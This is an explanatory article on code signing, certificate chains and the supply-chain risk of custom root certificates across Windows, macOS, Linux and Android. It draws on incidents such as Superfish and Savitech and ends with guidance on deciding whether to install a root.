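# Custom trust roots and supply-chain risk in distributing software and model weights

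## How a software signature comes to be trusted

Code signing attaches a digital signature to software so that a computer can check who released a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Windows and macOS check signatures on downloaded programs, Linux systems check them on packages, and Android phones check them on every app update. Some machine-learning developers now also sign model weights, the large files of numbers that hold what a model has learned.

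Each of these checks relies on the computer's trust store, a set of keys or certificates that it accepts without further proof. The computer accepts a signature if it can trace the signature back to an entry in the trust store. The operating system vendor usually fills the store, but a user, an administrator or an installer can add to it, and a root certificate added this way is a custom root. Whoever controls an entry can produce software that passes the check, including harmful software. Security specialists class this as a supply-chain risk because the attacker reaches victims through something they chose to install, instead of breaking into their machines one at a time.

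### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The hash can therefore stand in for the file. A hash alone doesn't show where the file came from, because anyone who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

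A software signer has a pair of keys, one private and one published. A signing tool hashes the file and computes a signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file's hash, but cannot use it to make new signatures.

In RSA, an old signature scheme still widely used, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a third number d. To sign a hash h, the signer computes s = h^d mod n, the remainder when h^d is divided by n. The checker tests whether s^e mod n equals h. Suppose n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and the file's hash is 4. The signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16. Anyone who knows the public key can compute 16^3 mod 33 = 4 and see that it matches the hash. If someone changes the file so that its hash becomes 5, the check fails.

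With numbers this small, anyone can work out d. Real systems pad the hash before signing it and use far larger numbers. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the rules that certificate authorities and software vendors have agreed on for publicly trusted code signing, require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. A large quantum computer could still break such keys. Microsoft plans to sign Windows with quantum-resistant algorithms by default from 2027, according to ElevenForum's *Microsoft guidance to prepare Windows 11 ecosystem for next-generation code signing*.

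### Certificates and chains

A certificate identifies the owner of a public key. It is a small file that contains the owner's name, the public key, a validity period and a set of permitted uses, and is signed by a certificate authority (CA). For code signing, the CA/Browser Forum requires the certificate to include the publisher's legal name, which the CA must have verified.

But the authority's signature also needs checking, using the authority's own public key, which comes in another certificate. These checks have to end at a public key that the machine already trusts, which *Certification Path Building* (Cooper and colleagues, 2005) calls a trust anchor. In most systems, the anchor is a root certificate. A root certificate is self-signed, so its signature is no evidence of who owns it. The machine trusts it because it is on its list of trusted roots.

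Roots seldom sign publishers' certificates directly, and Microsoft's *Program Requirements* for authorities on the Windows list forbid it. The root signs an intermediate authority, and the intermediate signs the publisher. An invented chain of three certificates looks like this:

| Certificate | Issuer | Valid from | Valid until | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example Root | itself | 1 January 2020 | 31 December 2044 | none stated |
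| Example Code Signing CA | Example Root | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2033 | code signing |
| Fernhollow Software | Example Code Signing CA | 1 June 2026 | 31 August 2027 | code signing |

Fernhollow's certificate lasts only 457 days because the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum from 39 months to 460 days for certificates issued from 1 March 2026.

### Checking one installer

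Suppose Fernhollow signs an installer on 10 February 2027, and a user downloads and opens it on 5 May 2029. On Windows, the signature uses the Authenticode format. According to Microsoft's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature lets Windows verify that the file is signed, that it has not changed since publication, and that both the signer and the authority behind the signer are trusted.

Windows hashes the installer again and compares the result with the hash in the signature block. Authenticode can store the signature inside the file it covers. According to a Microsoft text quoted on the oss-sec mailing list, the hash calculation leaves out certain fields of the file so that embedding the signature does not change the hash. An administrator should therefore expect a program's Authenticode hash to differ from its ordinary SHA-256 hash.

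Windows takes the public key from Fernhollow's certificate and checks the signature with it. If both steps succeed, the holder of the matching private key signed this content. This doesn't prove that the holder is Fernhollow, because anyone can create a key pair and a certificate with Fernhollow's name in it and pass the same checks.

Next, Windows tries to build a chain of certificates from Fernhollow's to a root in the trust store. The signature block can carry the certificates it needs, and each publicly trusted certificate below the root also contains a web address for its issuer's certificate. The issuer name in each certificate has to match the subject name in the next one up, byte for byte under the Forum's rules, and the key in the upper certificate has to verify the signature on the lower one. In this example, the chain runs from Fernhollow to Example Code Signing CA to Example Root.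 If Example Root is missing from the store, the installer fails the check until somebody adds it, even though every signature is mathematically correct.

**Permitted uses.** A certificate for a website should not be usable for signing programs. The extended key usage field prevents this by listing the certificate's permitted purposes, such as code signing, web-server authentication or timestamping. Authenticode requires the signer's certificate to list code signing, according to the documentation of Signify, a software library for checking these signatures. A second field, key usage, limits the cryptographic operations the key may be used for. If a certificate has both fields, *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008), an internet standard, allows only uses consistent with both.

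The Forum doesn't allow code-signing certificates to permit web-server authentication or "any use", and it requires separate intermediates for code signing and timestamping. It forbids the extended key usage field in root certificates, so settings in the trust store determine what a root is trusted for. *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) counted 12 such settings per root at Microsoft, 11 at Mozilla and 7 at Apple, and found that each vendor applies them at its own discretion. Two vendors can therefore include the same root but trust it for different purposes.

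**Dates and the timestamp.** On 5 May 2029 Fernhollow's certificate is twenty months past its end. If Windows had only the current date to go by, it would have to reject the installer, and publishers would need to re-sign every old release that anyone might still install. A timestamp avoids that. Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures* describes how the signing tool gets one:

1. It copies the signature it has just made.
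2. It sends that signature to a timestamp server.
3. The server returns a signed statement of the time at which it received it.
4. The tool attaches the statement to the original signature as a countersignature.

The server needs only the signature, so the publisher does not have to show it an unreleased program.

Windows can now confirm that Fernhollow's certificate was valid on 10 February 2027, so the installer passes. Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management* requires the time of signing to fall within the validity periods of both the signing certificate and the timestamp authority's certificate. The signature then stays valid after both have expired, unless someone revokes either certificate. The Forum's section on *Certificate operational periods and key pair usage periods* allows a timestamp certificate to last up to 135 months. If the one in this example runs from January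 2026 to December 2036, the installer still passes in 2038.

The service that Microsoft describes there, now called Artifact Signing, depends entirely on timestamps. Its certificates last only 72 hours, and a signature without a timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. Even timestamped signatures can stop being valid. A certificate can carry an optional "lifetime signing" entry that makes its signatures invalid when the certificate expires, even if they are timestamped. Microsoft also reserves the right to disable old code-signing roots in Windows 10 once their algorithms are too weak, and gives 2030 as the end date for 2,048-bit RSA.

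**Revocation.** Last, Windows can check whether the authority has revoked the certificate. Authorities publish signed lists of revoked certificates, and many also answer online queries about individual certificates. Under the general internet standard, a complete list covers only unexpired certificates, because expired ones are assumed to be useless. But a timestamped software signature can remain valid after its certificate expires, so the Forum requires a revoked code-signing certificate to stay on the list for at least ten years after it expires.

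A revocation carries a date, and signatures timestamped before that date can remain valid. Microsoft's two accounts of timestamps can therefore both be right, even though the older one says that a timestamped signature can remain valid after revocation and the newer one says that it cannot.

### Four ways to anchor trust

The steps above apply to systems that, like Windows, rely on a list of trusted authorities. In other systems, the chain of trust ends in a different kind of anchor, and the differences matter most when an anchor can no longer be trusted.

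| Model | Who can add an anchor | What one bad anchor can sign |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-run list (Windows) | Microsoft, for all machines; an administrator, for one machine or a fleet; a user, for their own account | Any program, in any publisher's name |
| One vendor as gatekeeper (macOS) | Apple; users can make exceptions or switch the check off | With Apple's own signing authority, anything; with one developer's key, anything in that developer's name that gets through Apple's scan |
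| Keys per repository (Linux packages) or per app (Android updates) | On Linux, the machine's administrator; on Android, whoever signed the copy that the user first installed | On Linux, any package the repository can supply; on Android, updates to that app |
| Identity in a public log | The person checking, who names the identity to expect | Anything under that identity; with a bad certificate issuer, anything under any identity |

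In 2022, Purushothaman and colleagues found 432 root certificates from 133 organisations on Microsoft's list for Windows, compared with 159 certificates on Apple's list and 158 on Mozilla's. More than half of the certificates on Microsoft's list, 247, were on neither of the others. Not all of the 432 are used for code signing, but Windows users still depend on many organisations, few of which they are likely to know.

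A fresh Windows installation holds only some of the roots on Microsoft's trusted list. When Windows checks a certificate chain that ends at another listed root, it downloads that root and adds it to the store, as Microsoft's *Trusted Signing FAQ* describes. A root can therefore appear on a machine later without anyone installing it by hand.

One bad root is dangerous because authorities on the web can generally issue a certificate for any name, whether or not its owner asked for one (Fotouhi Tehrani, Osterweil and colleagues, 2024, *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI*). The same holds for publishers' names unless something else restricts the authority. To limit this risk, Microsoft requires authorities to pass a yearly audit and, when it asks them to revoke a certificate, to comply or request an exception within 24 hours. It can also stop trusting an authority's new certificates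 while still accepting its existing ones. In February 2025 it announced that Windows would distrust certificates from a group of Entrust roots if they were issued after 16 April (Microsoft, 2025). These controls do not cover private roots. Administrators can install their own authority for verifying software (Microsoft, *Trusted Root Certification Authorities certificate store*), and the Forum's rules exclude such internal authorities.

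Apple issues the certificates itself for software distributed outside its App Store. A developer signs the program with a Developer ID certificate, and then the developer or anyone else in the distribution chain can submit it to Apple for notarisation. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, the developer's signature shows that nobody has tampered with the software since signing. Notarisation shows that Apple checked a copy and found no known malware.

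The check is an automated scan that usually takes less than an hour. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* warns developers not to confuse it with App Store review. If the scan finds no problem, Apple issues a ticket, which the developer can attach to the program. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that vets downloads, can also look up the ticket online.

This gives Apple a record of the software distributed under each developer's key, which Microsoft's model lacks. A developer whose key leaks can look for versions they never made and have Apple revoke only the tickets for those versions. On Windows, a thief can sign a program and show it only to the victim. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) calls the Windows system opaque because nobody can find misused certificates by scanning the network, as researchers do for websites.

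Gatekeeper makes macOS users depend on one company, Apple, but they can override it. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* states that users can allow software signed with other identities, or turn Gatekeeper off, unless their organisation prevents it. To allow a single program, users can click "Open Anyway", and macOS then saves the exception, according to Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection*.

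**Linux packages and Android apps** usually don't rely on a certificate authority. On Debian and Ubuntu, a repository's key signs an index that is linked by a series of hashes to every package in the repository, so one signature covers thousands of files. The administrator decides which keys to accept. Because packages install with full control of the machine, accepting a bad key is a serious risk. Older configurations increased this risk by accepting any key in a shared folder for any repository. The "Signed-By" setting now ties a key to its own repository.

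An Android phone compares an update with the installed copy and accepts it if the same key signed both or if the old key has authorized a new one. The certificate is normally self-signed, so the name in it does not prove who the developer is. A stolen key therefore threatens only the apps it signs, which is about as narrow a limit as any of these systems achieves. But the comparison cannot verify the first installation. If that copy came from an impostor, the phone will reject the real developer's updates.

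**An identity in a public log.** Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues a certificate that lasts minutes and names an email account or an automated build job. It records the signature in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. The person checking the signature has to specify which identity they expect. If they accept any valid entry in the log, they learn little more than that somebody signed the file.

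Narrow trust anchors limit the damage from one bad key, but somebody has to choose each anchor correctly. Users who rely on a broad list of trusted authorities avoid that work but are exposed to the weakest authority on the list.

### Unchanged, signed by, safe

A valid signature on a program supports the claims that the file is unchanged and that a particular party signed it, each subject to a condition. It does not support the claim that the program is safe, though people tend to confuse the three.

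A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed. If an intruder alters the source code or the build machine before then, the publisher signs the altered program and every signature check succeeds.

Verifying a signature shows which key made it. The signer's name comes from the certificate, and it can be wrong if someone else gets hold of the key or obtains a certificate under false pretences. The Stuxnet worm carried signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. In 2017, Kozák and colleagues observed underground vendors selling new certificates, complete with a publisher identity, for a few hundred dollars each.

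Under the Forum's rules, a code-signing certificate identifies "only the publisher of software", not any particular program, and does not certify that the software is safe. Microsoft likewise says that a valid signature on a driver package shows authenticity and integrity, and leaves the user or administrator to decide, case by case, whether to install it. Apple's notarisation comes closest to a statement about safety, but it covers only malware that Apple could recognise on the day of the scan.

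Signatures do have some bearing on safety. Limiting the spread of malware is among the Forum's stated aims, and a verified name gives investigators a lead and lets the authority revoke the certificate. But security products also treat a signature as evidence of safety. Kozák and colleagues point out that a valid signature can help malware get past platform protections and virus scanners, which is a large part of why criminals pay for one.

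### Trusted publishers and trusted publishing

Besides its root store, Windows keeps a list of trusted publishers' signing certificates. If a publisher's certificate is on the list, Windows installs that publisher's signed driver packages without asking the user, according to Microsoft's *Trusted Publishers Certificate Store*. Unlike a root, an entry covers only one signing certificate and not others from the same authority, so an administrator has to add each certificate separately. This works poorly for certificates that last 72 hours. Microsoft's signing service puts a lasting identifier in every certificate it issues, and other Windows policies can refer to that identifier instead.

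Microsoft's *Signature Categories and Driver Installation* describes a "trusted" driver package as one from a publisher whom the machine's user has explicitly chosen always to trust. Microsoft recommends silent installation only for an organisation's internal systems, and says nobody should use it for drivers distributed outside the organisation.

Trusted publishing is a way for package registries such as PyPI, the main index of Python software, to accept uploads from developers. A project's maintainer tells the registry which build service may publish the project, such as a particular workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub. When that workflow runs, it proves its identity with a short-lived token, and the registry lets it upload. The maintainer no longer has to store a long-lived password that a thief could copy. PyPI also calls the build service a "trusted publisher", but the service does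 not appear in any Windows list of trusted publishers, and a user who installs the package has not agreed to trust anyone new. If an attacker gets malicious code into the project and the approved workflow builds it, the registry will still accept the upload.

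## What an added root or publisher allows

Suppose Fernhollow, the invented publisher from the installer example, stops buying certificates from a public authority and creates its own root. Its next installer adds that root to the Windows trust store. The user wanted one program, but from then on the machine accepts anything signed with Fernhollow's root key or with a key that the root key has certified.

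Windows still checks that software in the usual way, but whoever holds the root key can make every check succeed. They can issue a code-signing certificate in Microsoft's name with any dates they choose, and its chain will end at a trusted root. Checking for revocation doesn't help, because the key holder also publishes the list of revoked certificates. If Windows accepts the root for timestamping, the key holder can also certify a false signing date.

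Alsaid and Mitchell worked through such an attack on Windows 2000 in *Installing Fake Root Keys in a PC*. The attacker creates one key pair for an authority and another for a software supplier, then uses the first to certify the second under a reputable company's name. If the authority's root is in the store, the browser shows that company's name when it asks the user whether to trust the program.

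Once a user adds Fernhollow's root, the machine accepts programs signed with Fernhollow's key, even if they are written later or by someone else. These include programs signed by a thief who copies the key or by a company that buys Fernhollow ten years later.

### Where an added anchor takes effect

Windows keeps a root store for each user account and another for the whole machine. Every account inherits the machine's roots, as Microsoft's *Local Machine and Current User Certificate Stores* explains, so an administrator who adds one there changes what everybody on the computer trusts. A root in one user's store affects only that user. Driver installation ignores it, and so does App Installer, the Windows tool for installing app packages, according to Microsoft's *MSIX troubleshooting guide*. Microsoft's *How to troubleshoot app package signature errors* warns that a package's signature can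 look valid in its Properties window and still fail at installation, because the certificate is trusted only for the user, not for the machine.

A developer can test an app package without adding a root by putting its signing certificate in the Trusted People store. This store holds individual certificates, which Windows trusts directly without building a chain. Microsoft recommends it for test certificates and advises developers to remove them promptly after testing.

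Adding a certificate to the Trusted Publishers store mostly stops Windows from asking users whether to trust the signer. The certificate still needs a trusted root behind it, so a self-signed certificate must also go into the trusted root store. The change matters most for users without administrator rights. Microsoft states that Windows never prompts these users about drivers. It automatically installs packages from trusted publishers and silently refuses all others, except those signed by Microsoft's own signing authorities.

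On current versions of Windows, a custom root does not replace Microsoft's signature on production drivers. Developers must submit all production driver packages to Microsoft for signing, according to Microsoft's *Deprecation of Software Publisher Certificates, Commercial Release Certificates, and Commercial Test Certificates*.

| Where the anchor sits | What the machine then accepts | What the addition does not change |
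|---|---|---|
| Windows root store, one user | Programs in any publisher's name and websites at any address, when that user's account runs the check | Other accounts; installation of app packages and drivers |
| Windows root store, whole machine | The same for every account, and app packages as well | The need for Microsoft's signature on production drivers |
| Windows Trusted Publishers | Software from one signing certificate, without a prompt: scripts and Office macros if the entry is per user, driver packages too if it is per machine | The need for a trusted root behind the certificate |
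| Windows Trusted People | App packages from one signing certificate, if the entry is in the machine's store; a per-user entry is not enough | Trust in any other certificate |
| macOS keychain | Websites at any address | Gatekeeper's check on programs |
| Linux system certificates | Websites at any address | Package signatures |
| Linux package-signing keys | Any package that the repository can supply | Encrypted connections |
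| Android user certificates | Websites, in browsers and in apps whose developers allow it | App signatures; connections made by most other apps |
| iPhone and iPad user certificates | Websites, once the user has turned on full trust | App signatures |
| Java certificate bundle | Connections made by programs that use that copy of Java, and signed Java archives | Programs that do not use that copy |
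| Python certificate bundle | Connections made by Python programs that use it, including package downloads | Signatures on files; programs outside Python |
| Owner keys for Secure Boot | Boot loaders and other code that runs before the operating system | Encrypted connections; ordinary programs |

Adding a custom root to the keychain, where macOS stores certificates and passwords, does not get a program past Gatekeeper. The rule, which Szorc quotes in *A Primer on Gatekeeper*, requires a certificate chain that ends at an Apple root and a notarisation signature from Apple, and a custom root can supply neither.

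Phones are stricter still. On an iPhone, a manually installed root is not trusted for encrypted connections until the user also turns on trust for it in Settings, according to Apple's *Trust manually installed certificate profiles in iOS, iPadOS and visionOS*. Since Android 7, most apps have not trusted user-added roots, though Chrome does.

Linux stores the certificates it trusts for encrypted connections separately from the keys it trusts for package repositories, so an administrator can add to one list without changing the other. The certificates are kept in folders such as /etc/ssl/certs, which MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Subvert Trust Controls via Install Root Certificate* (2025) recommends watching for unexpected changes.

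Many Java and Python programs use their own bundle of roots, so a root added to the operating system may have no effect on them. But recent versions of pip, Python's package installer, accept the operating system's roots as well as those in their own bundle.

Secure Boot is a check that a computer's firmware runs before the operating system starts. If the owner adds a signing key, the computer accepts any boot loader signed with that key. Code that runs this early can interfere with every later check, which makes this the most powerful addition in the table. A key is hard to add by accident because the process usually involves the firmware menu or a confirmation screen during a restart.

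### Replacing a download through a connection-only root

A root that affects only encrypted connections can still expose users to harmful software. The attacker needs the root's private key and control of some point on the network between the user and a download site, such as a public Wi-Fi hotspot. Malware can also redirect the traffic. According to the security company NetWitness, Retefe, a program that steals bank logins, added a root and changed the victim's proxy settings so that visits to certain banks went through the attackers' server.

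From there, the attacker presents a certificate for the download site, issued under the added root. The browser shows no warning, and the attacker can replace both the file and any hash listed beside it.

Whether the substituted file does harm depends on the checks that follow. Gatekeeper will normally block a program that lacks Apple's approval, and a Linux package manager will reject a package that does not match the repository's signed index. But a script or a file of model weights often has no signature, so the encrypted connection was its only protection. Administrators also tend to download a new repository's signing key over an ordinary web connection. An attacker who swaps that key can then sign packages that the package manager will accept, even though the added root was trusted only for connections.

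Most of the recorded abuse of added roots concerns network connections. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020) covers root installation as technique T1553.004 in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods attackers have used. Two of the entry's four examples, the Mac malware Dok and the use of a Windows certificate tool against bank customers, involve intercepting web traffic. A third, the banking malware RTM, can add a certificate to the Windows store. Only Hikit prepared the machine to accept signed software, by installing its own certificate as both a root and a trusted publisher.

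According to MITRE, an attacker can also copy the visible details of a genuine certificate chain into a false one, install the false root, and get malicious programs past some tools that check signatures. Four published examples are too few to show how often this happens.

### Superfish and Savitech

In August 2014 Lenovo began selling laptops in the United States with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program made by Superfish. To insert adverts into encrypted web pages, the program added a root and used it to issue a replacement certificate for each site the user visited. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, more than 750,000 people in the country bought a laptop with the program, and over half of them got the version that contained the root.

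All of those laptops carried the same private key, protected by the same password, "komodia", which was the name of the company that had supplied the interception tool. Security researchers cracked the password in less than an hour. Anyone could then use the key to impersonate any website to any affected laptop. *Lenovo Enables Man-in-the-Middle Attacks Via Superfish Adware* (Beattie, 2015) points out that the root was valid for every use, so it could also sign malware for those machines. Beattie knew of no such malware at the time, and the FTC complaint describes none.

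A researcher had told Lenovo about problems in September 2014. Lenovo started shipping a version without the root in December, but it did not update the laptops it had already sold and kept shipping others with the old version. Shops were still selling some of these in June 2015. That November, the CERT Coordination Center's *Dell System Detect installs root certificate and private key (DSDTestProvider)* (2015) reported that a Dell support program had also installed a root and its private key.

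Savitech, which makes controllers for USB audio devices, wanted to spare Windows XP users a warning about its driver, so its installer added a root certificate before the normal driver prompt appeared. The installer also ran on newer versions of Windows, where the root served no purpose. Researchers at NetWitness, who discovered the problem, found the certificate in both the root store and the Trusted Publishers store, marked for all purposes. When they removed it from an XP laptop after installing the driver, the audio still worked, so Savitech had needed the root for a few minutes at most.

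NetWitness thought Savitech's added root certificate might have little or no consequence, but the CERT Coordination Center's *Savitech USB audio drivers install a new root CA certificate* (2017) rated its basic severity at 8.8 out of 10, and at 5.2 after allowing for the available fix and the number of exposed machines. Both assessments depend on whether the private key stayed secret. There was no evidence that anyone had stolen it, but users couldn't check how well Savitech was guarding it.

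Many companies knowingly accept a similar risk. NetWitness notes that large organisations often install an all-purpose root on their Windows machines so that security equipment can inspect encrypted traffic. Unless the organisation restricts that root, anyone who steals its key from the equipment can sign software that all those machines will trust.

### Why the root outlasts the program

In security, persistence is an attacker's ability to keep access after a restart or a clean-up. An added root provides this without any program running.

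Uninstalling the software that added a root usually leaves the root behind. *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing*, a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Superfish victims to remove the certificate as well as the program. Savitech's corrected driver stopped adding a root but did not delete the old one. A root can also end up on a machine where nobody installed the original program, because Windows copies the machine's root store by default during an upgrade or a move to another computer, according to Microsoft's *Certificate Store Migration*.

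Roots also last a long time. Savitech's two known certificates expire on 30 December 2036. The older one dates from May 2012, so it is valid for more than 24 years, compared with the 460 days now allowed for a publicly trusted code-signing certificate.

Revocation rarely shortens this. An authority can revoke the certificates it has issued, but a root has no higher authority to revoke it. Timpson (2015), in *Lenovo’s Superfish Adware and the Perils of Self-Signed Certificates*, explained that vendors can revoke a compromised root from their own lists, whereas each Superfish victim had to remove the certificate individually. Vendors can also block a custom root they know about, so Timpson slightly overstated the point. Beattie reported that Microsoft, Google and other browser makers were preparing to do this for Superfish. But that root was in the news and on hundreds of thousands of laptops,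 and a vendor may never learn of a root that an attacker puts on a dozen machines.

Public authorities enter website certificates in transparency logs, where a site's owner can look for ones they never requested. Someone who issues certificates under a custom root doesn't need to log them, so the owner may have no public record to search. Timpson adds that Chrome's pinning, which makes the browser expect particular keys for certain sites, does not apply to certificates under a private root. This weakens one of MITRE's suggested defences, HTTP Public Key Pinning, which let websites tell browsers which keys to expect. Chrome and Firefox have since dropped that standard.

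### If someone can add a root, is the machine already lost?

Browser makers have left attacks that rely on an added root outside what they try to prevent. They have argued that anyone who can add a root could just as easily install malware, since a person who can run programs on a computer can replace the browser itself.

The argument is largely right for an attacker who already has administrator rights, because the root adds little to what that attacker can do. Alsaid and Mitchell anticipated the objection and gave two replies. The first was that the attack "cascades", because a single root admits any number of programs at any later time. A hidden remote-access program can do much the same, so the root is mainly more convenient. Their second reply was that virus scanners would catch a malicious program but could not distinguish a false root from a legitimate one. That was a good point in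 the Windows 2000 era but is weaker now, since Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint can raise an alert when a suspicious root is installed.

A recent espionage case supports the objection, but only in part. Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) describes a campaign against foreign embassies in Moscow by Secret Blizzard, a group that the US government links to Russia's security service, the FSB. The group could intercept traffic at the internet provider. It sent embassy computers to a page that probably displayed a certificate error and offered a download disguised as a Kaspersky antivirus installer. When a user approved the Windows permission prompt, the malware added root certificates and changed a setting so that Firefox would accept them too.

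The malware also created an administrator account, so the attackers controlled the machine by then. Microsoft assesses that the root also let them read most of the victim's browsing, including some login credentials, from their position at the provider. If the embassy's staff had deleted the malware and the extra account but missed the root, the group could probably have gone on reading the traffic.

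The objection is much weaker when the person who adds the root is not the person who later abuses it. Lenovo had full authority when it put Superfish on its laptops, but someone who extracted the key from one laptop could impersonate websites to all the others without any prior control over them. A thief who broke into Savitech and stole its key could have done the same.

By default, Windows lets people without administrator rights add a root to their own store. It shows them a warning with the certificate's thumbprint, a hash they could compare with one from the issuer, but Alsaid and Mitchell expected a typical user to keep clicking "OK". Some requests to add a root come from honest developers. The text editor Notepad++, for example, offered its users a root in 2025. A user who agrees has decided to trust one program from one developer, but the root gives far more power than that to anyone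 who holds the key, including someone who steals it.

Other attackers can write files but cannot run programs. *User Profiles* (Somé and Durumeric, 2025) examined the folders where browsers keep settings, extensions and custom roots, and found that neither Firefox nor Chromium-based browsers such as Chrome protected these roots against tampering. For instance, a flawed unzipping program might let a malicious archive overwrite files outside the folder where the user opened it, and an attacker could use this to add a root and redirect the browser's traffic.

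Somé and Durumeric regard this as more of a threat to selected targets than to the general public. The roots affect only connections. Some vendors replied that protecting the file system is the operating system's job. Still, the attack contradicts the claim that adding a root requires full control of a machine.

An added root can also let an attacker past application control, which many organisations use to block every program the administrator has not approved. Some rules approve software by the publisher's name. If a rule checks only the name and whether the certificate chain ends at a trusted root, anyone who holds the added root's key can issue a certificate with the right name and pass the check. Malicious software can then run on a locked-down machine whose user has no right to install anything. A Trusted Publishers entry can create a similar opening, which is one reason SignPath, a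 code-signing company, tells developers in its *Test certificates* guidance never to let their installers add one.

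## Deciding whether to install a root, and limiting it

Requests to install a root usually come from an employer, a development tool or the download page of a program that Windows doesn't recognise. They rarely mention narrower ways to get the same result, so the recipient has to look for them. A good first step is to find out what happens if the recipient refuses. If the only consequence is a warning that the user can dismiss once, the root isn't worth installing.

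### What to ask

1. Would something narrower do? Someone who wants one program only has to trust one file. A root suits people who must accept many certificates that don't exist yet, such as those a proxy creates for each website. Anyone who finds a narrower option can skip the remaining questions.
2. Who holds the private key, and where do they keep it? The best answer names a responsible team and a hardware device that signs without ever releasing the key. If every copy of a product contains the same private key, as with Superfish, refuse. Refuse as well if nobody can answer.
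3. What could the root sign? Hardly any root needs to vouch for both websites and software, so find out whether the certificate or a setting in the store restricts it.
4. How long will it last, and who will remove it? Savitech's root outlasted its purpose by years. Record a removal date and the name of the person responsible.
5. Who else would it expose, besides other users of the same computer? An employer's root on a personal laptop also covers private browsing, and a root in a disk image spreads to every machine that someone builds from it.
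6. Is it the right certificate? Compare its thumbprint with one that arrived by another route, such as a phone call or a second website, not with one printed beside the download.

### Alternatives, from narrow to wide

| What to allow | What gets in | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file, by its hash | That exact file | A new entry for every release, and for each component the program loads | Someone approves a file that was already malicious |
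| One signing certificate | Anything signed with its key | A new entry at each renewal | A thief who has the key can sign malware |
| One publisher, under an application-control policy | Anything signed in that publisher's name, including under future certificates | Someone has to write, test and maintain the policy | An impostor gets a certificate in the same name; the publisher's old or risky tools get in too |
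| A root, inside one program | Any certificate under the root, in that program | Separate settings for each program | The program may itself download and install software |
| A root, for the whole machine | Any certificate under the root, in every program that uses the system's store | Very little at first, then the work of tracking and removing it | Whoever gets the key can impersonate any website or software publisher |

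A home user usually has no application-control policy to edit, so allowing one file means checking its hash or signature against what the publisher has posted elsewhere, then dismissing the operating system's warning for that file alone.

Windows has two application-control systems. The older one, AppLocker, matches the publisher's name in the certificate, so the holder of an added root's key can get past its rules by issuing a certificate with an allowed name. App Control for Business can tie the name to the authority that issued the certificate, so the same name from another authority doesn't match. In either system, administrators can also require a minimum version to keep out old releases with known flaws. Both have an audit mode, in which Windows records what it would have blocked but lets it run. Leaving a new policy in that mode for a few weeks helps catch programs that people use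 only once a month.

Even a careful publisher rule can allow too many programs. Besides its word processor, a large software company signs script interpreters and debugging tools, which an intruder can use to run unsigned code. An organisation that needs one program from such a company should limit the rule to that program by name.

The setting for trusting a root in only one program differs by program. Firefox can hold the root in its own store. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, adds roots from the file named in NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS to its built-in list. Python's Requests library has a similar setting, REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE, but its file replaces the usual list, so connections to ordinary websites fail if the file contains only the company's root.

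### Limiting a root that has to go in

On Windows, an administrator can open the root's properties and enable only the purposes it needs. If only server authentication is enabled, someone who steals the root's key can still impersonate websites but can't sign programs that Windows will accept. A root for internal software should have code signing enabled and server authentication disabled. These settings apply to Windows' own checks, not to programs that keep a separate bundle of roots.

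Authorities can also put name constraints in a certificate, which limit the domains that certificates below it may cover. A company could restrict its internal website authority to addresses under its own domain. But software may ignore constraints in the root itself, because the formal check in the internet standard for certificates starts just below the root. A limit on domain names also does not restrict a code-signing certificate that contains no domain name, so the administrator has to restrict the permitted uses as well. Before relying on either limit, an administrator should issue a certificate that breaks it and confirm that the organisation's machines reject that certificate.

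### When a root is reasonable

**Internal company software.** A company that writes its own programs can sign them under a private authority and distribute the root through its management system. It controls both the key and the machines, so it carries most of the risk itself. It should use separate authorities for software and internal websites, because the people and servers that issue website certificates don't need to sign programs. A company with only a few tools may be better off with a publicly trusted certificate, which requires no added root.

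An appliance that inspects encrypted traffic sits between an organisation's computers and the internet. It decrypts each connection, examines the contents and opens a second connection to the website. Users' browsers receive only the certificate that the appliance creates, so they depend on the appliance to check the website's own certificate.

*The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) reports that many of the 13 appliances tested checked websites' certificates badly with their default settings. Four didn't check them at all, and one of those still didn't after the researchers switched the check on. An attacker between one of these four and the internet could impersonate any site, and staff would see no warning.

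Three of the 13 appliances came with a key pair pre-generated by the manufacturer, although the documentation for one said it created the pair during installation. An attacker could install their own copy, extract the key and use it against other customers, much as with Superfish. Nine appliances stored their private keys unencrypted, and on seven of those any unprivileged process could read the key.

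Waked and colleagues tested versions from 2017 and 2018, so these counts don't describe the products on sale now, but the same tests remain useful to a buyer. An administrator can check that the root certificates on two separate installations differ. They can also visit badssl.com, a public site with deliberately faulty certificates, from a computer behind the appliance and see whether the appliance blocks its test pages.

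**Test signing.** A developer's test key is usually stored in an ordinary file on a laptop, so the matching root should be installed on a virtual machine that the developer can reset afterwards. Some teams put a test certificate and its private key in their shared source code so that everyone can build the program. Anyone who can read the code can then sign software for every machine that trusts that certificate. Giving each developer a separate certificate that lasts a few weeks avoids this.

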